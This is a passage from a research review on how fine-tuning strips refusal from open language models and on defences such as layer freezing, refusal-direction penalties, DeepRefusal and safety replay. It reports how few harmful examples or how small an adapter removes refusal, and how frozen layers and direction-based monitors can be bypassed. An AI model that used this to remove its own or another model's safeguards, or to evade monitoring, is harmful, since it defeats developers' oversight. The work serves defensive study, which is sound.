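As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a patched activation at layer 15 contains the results of every earlier layer, so the experiment implicates the whole lower part of the network, not just layer 15. Lee and colleagues therefore froze all layers up to the measured depth and repeated the harmful training on the layers above. In Llama, they froze layers 0 to 17, the first 18 of 32. Refusal still fell from 92–96 percent to 0–1 percent after 100 harmful examples.

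The other five models gave the same result. As a control, the researchers froze the same number of layers at the opposite end of each network. The table also shows how often the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 rated the answers unsafe. The ranges cover three training runs.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal after freezing | Unsafe, nothing frozen | Unsafe, located layers frozen | Unsafe, other end frozen |
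|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

The location of the frozen layers made no useful difference to refusal rates, since the control left refusal at 0 to 7 percent. Freezing the located layers reduced unsafe answers in every model, though not by much in Llama, and freezing the other end mostly didn't.

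The two measures disagree because a model can avoid giving harmful help without refusing in the usual words. They conflicted on 9,653 of 91,090 answers to harmful requests, or 11 percent. In 92 percent of those conflicts, the answer contained no standard refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. Such answers made up 30 percent of all answers after freezing and 7 percent without it. Two-thirds of these answers contained an explicit legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal a company's data, the frozen Llama model repeated the request and added that this was illegal and unethical. Counting refusals alone therefore makes freezing look worse than it is, but even by Llama Guard's ratings, most of the models gave harmful answers most of the time.

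Refusal again fell to 0–1 percent when Lee and colleagues trained all the weights in Llama's upper layers, so the outcome did not depend on using adapters.

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) identified a run of middle layers as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones, and reported that freezing them during fine-tuning largely preserved safety. Lee and colleagues also tested this defence, freezing the published layers in four models and training on 100 harmful examples. Refusal fell from above 92 percent to between 0 and 19 percent, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere protected refusal about as well.

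These findings are compatible because the original evaluation used ordinary instructions and data that plants a hidden trigger, rather than openly harmful answers. Freezing the middle layers might still protect a model trained only on ordinary requests. Wei and colleagues found evidence against this with Alpaca, but they froze scattered weights instead of whole layers.

### Where the damage goes

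To see how training had removed refusal with the lower layers frozen, Lee and colleagues raised the boundary between frozen and trainable layers in Llama step by step and measured the recovery depth each time.

| Layers frozen | Recovery depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

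Freezing the first six layers had no effect because training could still change weights at the usual depth. Once the frozen layers included layer 15, the recovery depth increased to 27 or 28.

Some of this shift is unavoidable because the frozen layers are identical in the original and damaged models. Patching there has no effect, so the recovery depth has to lie above the boundary. But the boundary doesn't explain why patching at layers 18, 21 and 24 also failed. Even with the original activation supplied at layer 24, the changes above that layer were enough to prevent refusal, whereas in the unrestricted run the changes above layer 15 were not. Training with frozen layers had therefore produced a different kind of damage, which the upper layers could cause on their own.

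Patching in the opposite direction supports this. Lee and colleagues copied activations into the original Llama from the model trained with layers 0 to 17 frozen. At layer 28, this cut refusal from 93–95 percent to zero, whereas copying activations from a model with a harmless adapter left refusal at 78–85 percent.

The evidence for relocation is weaker in the other five models, where the researchers tried only one boundary per model. The recovery depth was usually two to four layers above the boundary, and up to nine in one Qwen run. Several of these models had recovered at or just below the boundary before freezing, so much of their shift could simply reflect which layers remained trainable.

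When more weights were frozen, training also changed the remaining ones more. As the boundary rose, the average change in each of Llama's trainable matrices grew to 157 percent of its unrestricted value, even though the total size of the weight change fell to 55 percent.

### When freezing does help

Freezing worked well when the training data contained only a few harmful examples. Lee and colleagues trained Llama on 100 examples, some harmful and some from an ordinary task. The table shows how often the model refused harmful requests afterwards.

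| Harmful share of the data | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Other end frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

At 5 percent, freezing the located layers preserved most of the refusals, and the model still learned the ordinary task nearly as well as with nothing frozen. Freezing the same number of layers elsewhere did not preserve refusals, so the benefit came from which layers were frozen, not how many. Freezing the located layers would protect a company that fine-tunes a model on customer data containing a few bad examples, but someone could defeat it by deliberately adding more.

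The number of harmful examples seems to matter more than their share of the data. When all the data was harmful, the frozen Llama still refused after 10 examples but had stopped by 25. Yet 15 harmful examples were too many even when they made up only 15 percent of the data. If the number matters more, a module that learns continually could eventually see enough harmful examples to stop refusing, even if its data is fairly clean. At 1 percent harmful, it would see 15 in its first 1,500 examples. The ordinary examples in between might slow the damage or add to it, but the experiments did not include runs that long.

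The limit also varied between models. After training on 25 harmful examples with its located layers frozen, OLMo 2 7B still refused 95 to 98 percent of harmful requests, compared with 33 to 60 percent for Qwen and 21 to 52 percent for Tülu.

The models differed more when the adapters could change only the last two layers or only the last one. All the training data in these runs was harmful.

| Model | Refusal, last two layers trained | Refusal, last layer trained | Unsafe answers, last layer trained |
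|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–1% | 0–3% | 45–62% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 1–4% | 0–4% | 51–61% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 1–6% | 6–11% | 29–59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 6–13% | 7–10% | 0–3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33–50% | 66–73% | 3–5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 71–78% | 90–96% | 0% |

An adapter on a single layer removed Llama's refusals. Judging by its matrix dimensions, the adapter has roughly 430,000 trainable parameters, or about 0.005 percent of the model. This is direct evidence that a very small module confined to one layer can remove refusal when its training data pushes it to.

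The two OLMo models kept much of their refusal under the same treatment, and Qwen stopped refusing but gave almost no harmful answers. Lee and colleagues did not establish why the OLMo models are more resistant. It may only take more training to remove these models' refusal, since no run used more than 100 harmful examples.

A learning module in the first layers was more dangerous. With only the first four layers trainable, refusal fell to between 0 and 32 percent in all six models, and 50 to 95 percent of answers were unsafe. With only the last four trainable, OLMo 2 13B still refused 57 to 69 percent of the time. Damage to the first layers can spread through all the later ones, while the last layers have to work with what earlier layers have already computed. This favours attaching a learning module to the last layers, at least in some models.

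### Why a located behaviour may not be defensible

Patching shows that, in one damaged model, undoing the changes up to a certain layer is enough to restore refusal. Freezing the located weights protects refusal only if no permitted change to the remaining weights can remove it. Patching can't establish this, because it tests only the changes that training happened to make in that model.

Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to describe the underlying problem. Blocking one of two components prevents a result that requires both, but not a result that either can produce alone. The loss of refusal follows the second pattern in most of these models, because changes to either the lower or the upper layers can cause it.

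The residual stream makes such alternatives likely, since any later layer can subtract what the frozen layers have added. Lee and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction in the final layer alone eliminated refusal in the original models, so these models depend on that direction right up to the output. Frozen lower layers can therefore keep writing an intact refusal signal that never affects the reply, which fits the account in which compliance outweighs refusal near the output.

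Patching may also identify places where the behaviour does not originate. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that the technique finds where a signal takes effect, including points that only route or collect signals from elsewhere.

Research on factual knowledge had already found that locating where a model stores a fact does not show where best to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a form of patching to locate 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and then edited the model at various layers to replace each fact with a false one. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the location of the fact raised this only to 94.8 percent. Edits at nearly every layer tested succeeded more than 96 percent of the time on average, so edits to many other layers could override a fact stored in one.

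Location is sometimes more informative than that. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that generate text by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the strength of localisation correlated with editing success at 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, and 0.33 in another, Dream. These figures compare whole layers, whereas Hase and colleagues asked whether the location of an individual fact predicts the best place to edit it. Showing that a located part of the model controls a behaviour still requires trying to change that behaviour by editing other parts.

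Developers could also try to keep refusal from depending on a single part of the network. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) describes a method that freezes a model's original safety neurons and gradually removes them during fine-tuning, so that new ones form in other parts of the network. The paper reports that attacks that delete a few weights then stop working. Further training is a different threat because it can bypass a mechanism without deleting any of it.

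### Five checks for a confined update

Lee and colleagues propose five checks for any defence based on locating a behaviour. A claim that a confined update is safe should pass the same checks, because it also assumes that some part of the network can't be affected.

1. Test the defence against someone who knows how it works. Freezing looked effective until the harmful training made full use of the layers that remained. More generally, defences tuned to one kind of update can fail against another. A learning module should therefore face data that pushes against refusal as hard as its design allows. Random changes to the weights are no substitute. Ponkshe and colleagues cite earlier work in which random changes within a certain range left safety intact, while fine-tuning moved the weights outside that range.

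2. Report the range in which the defence works. For Llama with its lower layers frozen, "protects refusal" is true at 5 harmful examples and false at 100. For a module that keeps learning, the range should also cover how many updates it has received.

3. Measure the response to harmless requests. Adding the refusal direction back to a damaged Qwen model raised its refusal of harmful requests to 98 percent, almost the original level, but it then refused 66 percent of plainly harmless ones as well. A module could pass a safety test in the same way, by making the model refuse too much.

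4. Compare the defence with a control of the same size. Freezing equally many layers at the other end showed that position mattered at low doses. In another test, a repair that targeted particular parts of a harmful update worked no better against two kinds of attack than shrinking the whole update by the same amount. For a memory layer, a suitable control would update the same number of randomly chosen slots.

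5. Give the developer a signal that shows when the defence has failed. Lee and colleagues built a detector from the shape of the weight changes and set it to raise few false alarms on harmless adapters. It caught only 3 of 14 cases in which a repair had failed. A classifier that reads harmfulness from the activations is another candidate, but its scores drift as the model changes. On new prompts, a classifier trained on the original Llama averaged 60 percent accuracy on the damaged versions, where guessing would give 50. Resetting its threshold using harmless prompts raised this to 71 percent.

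## Can refusal and character be held in place during further training?

Freezing the weights behind refusal often fails because further training can still remove refusal by changing the other weights. Other methods let the weights change but hold steady, for example, the activations along the refusal direction or the model's answers to harmful requests. Nearly all the tests of these methods trained only adapters or similar small modules, so the results are directly relevant to updates confined in this way. The results cover only refusal, because none of the studies measured character traits such as sycophancy or malice.

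### Penalising movement along the refusal direction

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked how the refusal direction turns during training. They trained adapters on the attention matrices of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, using about 16,700 harmless examples of reasoning and everyday instructions. At intervals they re-extracted the direction and measured its cosine similarity with the original. It turned steadily in all three models, fastest during the first of ten passes through the data, and it turned strongly in the layers closest to the output.

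Their method, ProCon, adds a penalty to the training loss. Let $r^{(l)}$ be the original refusal direction at layer $l$, and let $z_{t,j}^{(l)}$ be the projection onto it, at training step $t$, of the activation for token $j$ of the reply. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{l}\sum_{j} \left| z_{t,j}^{(l)} - z_{0,j}^{(l)} \right|\right],$$

where $z_{0,j}^{(l)}$ is the projection before training and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If one token's projection at one layer moves from 2 to 2.5, the loss rises by $0.5\alpha$.

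The penalty depends only on the training examples, which are nearly all harmless. It would catch a module that pushes every activation the same way, including on harmless text, but not a change that occurs only on harmful requests. Du and colleagues therefore also tried adding 1,000 safety examples. A strong penalty throughout training made the model worse at its new task, so in another version they applied it only in the early passes. The table shows average attack success rates over six tests, four of which use jailbreaks.

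| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1% | 5.7% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% | 71.3% | 69.1% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% | 62.7% | 36.3% |
| Strong early penalty | 20.5% | 37.9% | 33.5% |
| Strong early penalty and safety examples | 12.9% | 9.2% | 17.6% |

The combined version's accuracy on the reasoning task stayed within one point of ordinary fine-tuning in every model. But it is unclear how much of the protection comes from the penalty. Safety examples alone brought Llama 2 down to 35.3 percent, so the penalty clearly helped there. The researchers did not report that comparison for the other two models, and in Llama 3 the safety examples made a large difference. The researchers also did not measure over-refusal, which safety examples can cause.

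Removing the penalty after the early passes suits a single round of customisation. A module that keeps learning would later be trained on new data, which could start another period of fast turning. Keeping a very light penalty after the early passes changed attack success by about three points at most and did not always lower it, but that test used the same data throughout.

### Limiting what a module may write

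*RefusalGuard*, a paper from May 2026, applies a similar penalty to a module that writes straight to the residual stream. The method freezes the whole model and trains small modules that edit the activations at chosen layers. If a module changes an activation at layer $l$ by $\delta^{(l)}$, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| P^{(l)} \delta^{(l)} \right\|^2\right],$$

where $P^{(l)}$ keeps only the part of the edit that lies in the refusal subspace, the space spanned by a cone of refusal directions from the original model. Edits at right angles to that subspace cost nothing. The method therefore targets the direction condition for a global change, by discouraging the module from writing along the refusal directions at all.

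The table shows Llama 3.1 8B before and after 1,000 training steps. Alignment is the cosine similarity between a harmful request's activation and its projection onto the refusal subspace. Cone drift is 0 if the subspace extracted after training matches the original and 1 if the two are perpendicular.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
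| Size of the projection, relative to the start | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Cone drift | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Attack success rate | 7% | 41% | 12% |

A penalty five times as strong kept attack success at 7 percent but lowered the task score to 74.9, compared with 78.1 without any penalty. When the training data was medical questions, attack success on the AdvBench requests was 35 percent with a standard adapter and 4 percent with *RefusalGuard*, which lowered medical accuracy by 1.7 points.

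The paper reports that after training on ten harmful examples, the protected Llama refused 99 percent of the AdvBench requests, yet 21 percent of its answers received the top harmfulness rating. One of these measures must be wrong for many of the answers.

The refusal subspace also seems to contain more than refusal. An alignment of 0.91 means 83 percent of an activation's squared length lies in the subspace, which has four of the model's 4,096 dimensions. A component that large probably appears on all prompts, so the penalty may restrain the module much more broadly than intended. Penalising an equally active subspace unrelated to refusal would test this. The paper's ablations vary the size of the cone, the layer and the strength of the penalty, but not the choice of subspace. Testing an unrelated subspace matters because random directions did as well as alignment directions when Ponkshe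 and colleagues tried to filter harm out of an update.

Ten harmful examples are also a weak test. When Lee and colleagues froze Llama's lower layers, the model withstood 10 such examples but not 25. *RefusalGuard* does not report how often its model refuses harmless requests, so some of the model's very high refusal rate could come from over-refusal.

### Training refusal to work without the direction

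Developers could instead make refusal depend less on one direction before they release a model. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, describe a method called DeepRefusal, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests while randomly ablating its refusal direction. At layer $l$ and token $t$, the activation becomes

$$h' = h - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\,(r \cdot h)\, r,$$

where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. At $p = 0.5$, ablation therefore applies to a quarter of the combinations of layer and token on average. In some training examples a harmful answer has already begun, and the model learns to break it off with a refusal.

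The table shows the effect of $p$ in Llama 3 8B. The middle column is the attack success rate when the researchers ablated the trained model's refusal direction everywhere. Over-refusal is the share of 200 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model refused.

| $p$ | Attack success under ablation | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
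| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

The benefit appears suddenly between 0.3 and 0.5, while over-refusal rises throughout. At 0.5, knowledge scores barely changed and mathematics fell from 75.4 to 72.4. The conversation quality rating fell from 6.9 to 5.9, although refusal training without ablation also lowered it, to 6.3.

DeepRefusal did not spread refusal out equally well in every model. In Llama 2 7B, ablating the original direction no longer produced any harmful answers after DeepRefusal, but ablating a direction extracted from the retrained model produced them 36.9 percent of the time. Some of the model's refusal had apparently become concentrated along a different direction.

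Xie and colleagues state that fine-tuning attacks are outside their scope. They show that refusal can survive the loss of a direction, but fine-tuning can strengthen compliance until it outweighs refusal, without suppressing any particular direction. Training an ordinary adapter on top of a DeepRefusal model, and another on the same model trained with $p = 0$, would show whether spreading refusal helps against fine-tuning.

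### Rehearsing safety as an old task

Catastrophic forgetting suggests another remedy. If refusal is something the model learned earlier and is now forgetting, methods that preserve old skills should also preserve refusal. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested several of them. They gave a base Llama 2 7B model safety training on 10,000 examples, then trained an adapter on 5,000 school mathematics problems. The methods differ in what they hold fixed:

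| Method | What it holds fixed | Attack success | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 66.0% | 24.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | Weights important for safety | 44.8% | 23.8 |
| Learning without forgetting (LwF) | Final activations on the new data | 2.7% | 20.4 |
| A-GEM | The loss on stored safety examples, which may not rise | 0.9% | 22.6 |
| Dark experience replay (DER) | Word scores on stored safety examples | 0.5% | 22.0 |

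EWC adds the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$, where $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$ is a weight's value after safety training and $F_i$ is its Fisher information. This is in effect a soft version of freezing the safety-critical weights. EWC protected refusal least, possibly because it scores each weight separately. A change spread over many weights can have a large combined effect even if each weight looks unimportant by itself.

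Methods that hold the model's behaviour fixed did much better, but LwF, which stores no safety examples, works only while the new data is fairly clean. When a fifth of the new data was harmful, attacks succeeded 55.6 percent of the time with LwF and 3.5 percent with DER. But with a tenth of the data harmful, DER refused 14.4 percent of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 3.0 percent for LwF and 1.3 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

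In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on three tasks in a row: code, German summaries and science questions. They trained a new adapter for each task and merged it into the model before starting the next. Each task had 5,000 examples, plus the same 500 safety examples, which consisted of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers.

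Replay can use such examples in two ways, which the researchers switched on and off independently:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{copy}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}.$$

The copying term trains the model to reproduce the stored answers. The matching term (DER) keeps the model's word scores on those answers close to the original model's. The table shows averages over three task orders, and its over-refusal results come from harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones.

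| Training | Mistral, attack success | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, attack success | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and copying | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and matching | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Tasks, copying and matching | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching preserved the original model's behavior, so Mistral still answered half of the harmful requests. Copying made both models safer than the originals, but Mistral then refused two-thirds of the harmless prompts. On an easier set of harmless prompts, Llama's refusal rate rose from 4.8 to 24.9 percent with copying and was 4.5 percent with matching.

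The effects of copying and matching overlap. Copying lowered the success rate of attacks on Mistral by 68.6 points alone and by 39.6 points when added to matching. Making half of the stored examples harmless requests reduced Mistral's over-refusal by 11 to 15 points but raised attack success by 1 to 6 points.

Scores on the three tasks hardly differed between methods, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss both the lost refusals and the excess ones. Task order also affected safety. Without replay, attacks on Llama succeeded 10.4 percent of the time after it trained on science questions first, and 47.7 percent of the time on average after it trained on them last. A safety test after one update may therefore be a poor predictor of how the same data would affect the model later in training.

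Another method uses no stored safety examples and instead leaves out the most damaging new ones. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained adapters on four tasks in sequence, using only the fifth of each batch whose gradients were closest to the median size. Compared with training on all the data, this lowered average attack success from 36.7 to 10.2 percent in Qwen2.5 7B and from 44.2 to 18.3 percent in Llama 3.1 8B. Training on a random fifth gave 31.1 percent in Qwen and 31.9 percent in Llama, so nearly half of the improvement in Llama came from using less data. Selecting the examples took about 51 percent more computation.

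The examples with the largest gradients tended to be questions with very short answers, which differ from a chat model's usual style. This conflicts with the finding in *DataShield* that open-ended questions, which have longer answers, did the most damage. A filter designed for one dataset may therefore discard the wrong examples in another.

### Does a fixed direction mean fixed behaviour?

ProCon and *RefusalGuard* both assume that a model keeps refusing if its refusal geometry does not change. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this by extracting the refusal direction again after training, comparing it with the original, and then ablating it to measure what share of refusals disappeared.

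| Training | Mistral, similarity to original | Mistral, refusals removed | Llama, similarity to original | Llama, refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 42% | 1.00 | 69% |
| Tasks only | 0.74 | −29% | 0.89 | 65% |
| Tasks and copying | 0.72 | 19% | 0.83 | 6% |
| Tasks and matching | 0.98 | 32% | 1.00 | 71% |
| Tasks, copying and matching | 0.96 | 30% | 0.99 | 54% |

(The negative figure means that ablation slightly increased refusals in a model that had few left.)

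In Mistral, training on the tasks alone and training with copied refusals turned the direction by almost the same amount, but attack success was 70 percent after the first and 1 percent after the second. How far the direction has turned therefore doesn't show whether the model has become safer or more dangerous.

After copying, the Llama model refused nearly every harmful request, but ablating its refusal direction removed only 6 percent of those refusals. Refusal had come to depend on something else, similar to what DeepRefusal is designed to produce. The test used 60 harmful prompts and one fixed layer per model, so a different layer might have yielded a stronger direction. Even so, a defence that anchored the original direction would have preserved something this model hardly used any more.

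Behaviour can also change while the refusal direction barely moves. ProCon's light penalty reduced how far the direction rotated in Llama 3, but attack success only fell from 71.3 to 62.7 percent. Guo and colleagues' account of harmless fine-tuning could explain this, since an intact refusal signal has little effect once compliance outweighs it.

Anchoring is still useful when training would otherwise push along the refusal direction, and *RefusalGuard*'s figures suggest that this often happens. But the replay results suggest that holding the model's answers fixed is better, since matching those answers kept attack success and over-refusal near their original levels in both models. Matching also kept the refusal direction almost unchanged, without a penalty on changes to it.

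Nobody appears to have run the equivalent comparison for character. ProCon's loss would work with a persona vector instead of the refusal direction, and replay could use ordinary conversations that show the intended manner. Protecting character could interfere with learning more than protecting refusal did, since removing a persona subspace stopped Nadaf's model from learning its narrow task. Activation capping avoids this problem by correcting activations while the model runs, but it has to stay on whenever the model is used.

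### Projections as alarms

A developer could also leave training unconstrained and monitor the refusal and persona directions for unwanted changes. Arditi and colleagues extracted refusal directions from 256 prompts, so repeating the measurement after every update would take little compute. Monitoring is easier with a confined module, because the developer can record everything the module writes and project it onto saved refusal and persona directions. This record would miss indirect effects, where the module writes at right angles to a direction and the frozen layers turn that into a change along it.

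The refusal direction's similarity to the original can be a poor measure of whether a model still refuses harmful requests. In the runs by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, an alarm set to go off when similarity fell below 0.8 would have flagged the Mistral model that answered only 1 percent of harmful requests, but missed the rise in attack success against Llama from 5.8 to 38.3 percent.

The size of the projection on harmful requests looks more promising. In the *RefusalGuard* run without a penalty, it fell at every checkpoint as attack success rose. But this was one run on one model, and any measure that falls steadily during training would have shown the same pattern.

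A refusal projection may also capture only part of the damage. In Lee and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning, the weight changes lay 2.1 to 2.5 times as much along the refusal direction as along a random one, but most of the change was still in other directions. When they tried to repair Llama by steering along the refusal direction, their best result was a refusal rate of 37 percent, compared with 92 percent originally. An alarm should therefore also track the compliance direction, along which *DataShield* measured a clear shift after harmless fine-tuning.

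OpenAI's toxic persona latent is the best candidate for an early warning that training is damaging a model's character, since its activation rose before the misalignment score did. It might miss kinds of bad character that were absent from the models used to select it.

Penalizing movement along the refusal direction during training would make that direction less useful for detecting a loss of refusal. The penalty keeps measurements along it normal, so any loss of refusal would have to come through changes that those measurements don't capture. A developer who uses this penalty would do better to monitor something it doesn't constrain, such as the gap between the scores for refusing and complying.

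*Skin-Deep* looks for a low-dimensional structure behind refusal in a model's activations before any further training, and tests whether a score summarizing that structure distinguishes fragile models from robust ones. The score could help a developer choose which model to build on. It has limited value as a forecast, however, because all but one of the models tested lost refusal completely after harmless fine-tuning. For those models, it could at most predict how quickly refusal would disappear. It also describes the model only at the start, so a developer would need to recalculate it as the model learned.

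A projection can miss lost refusals and raise false alarms, so it is better suited to deciding when to run a full set of behavioural tests, including tests with harmless requests, than to replacing them.
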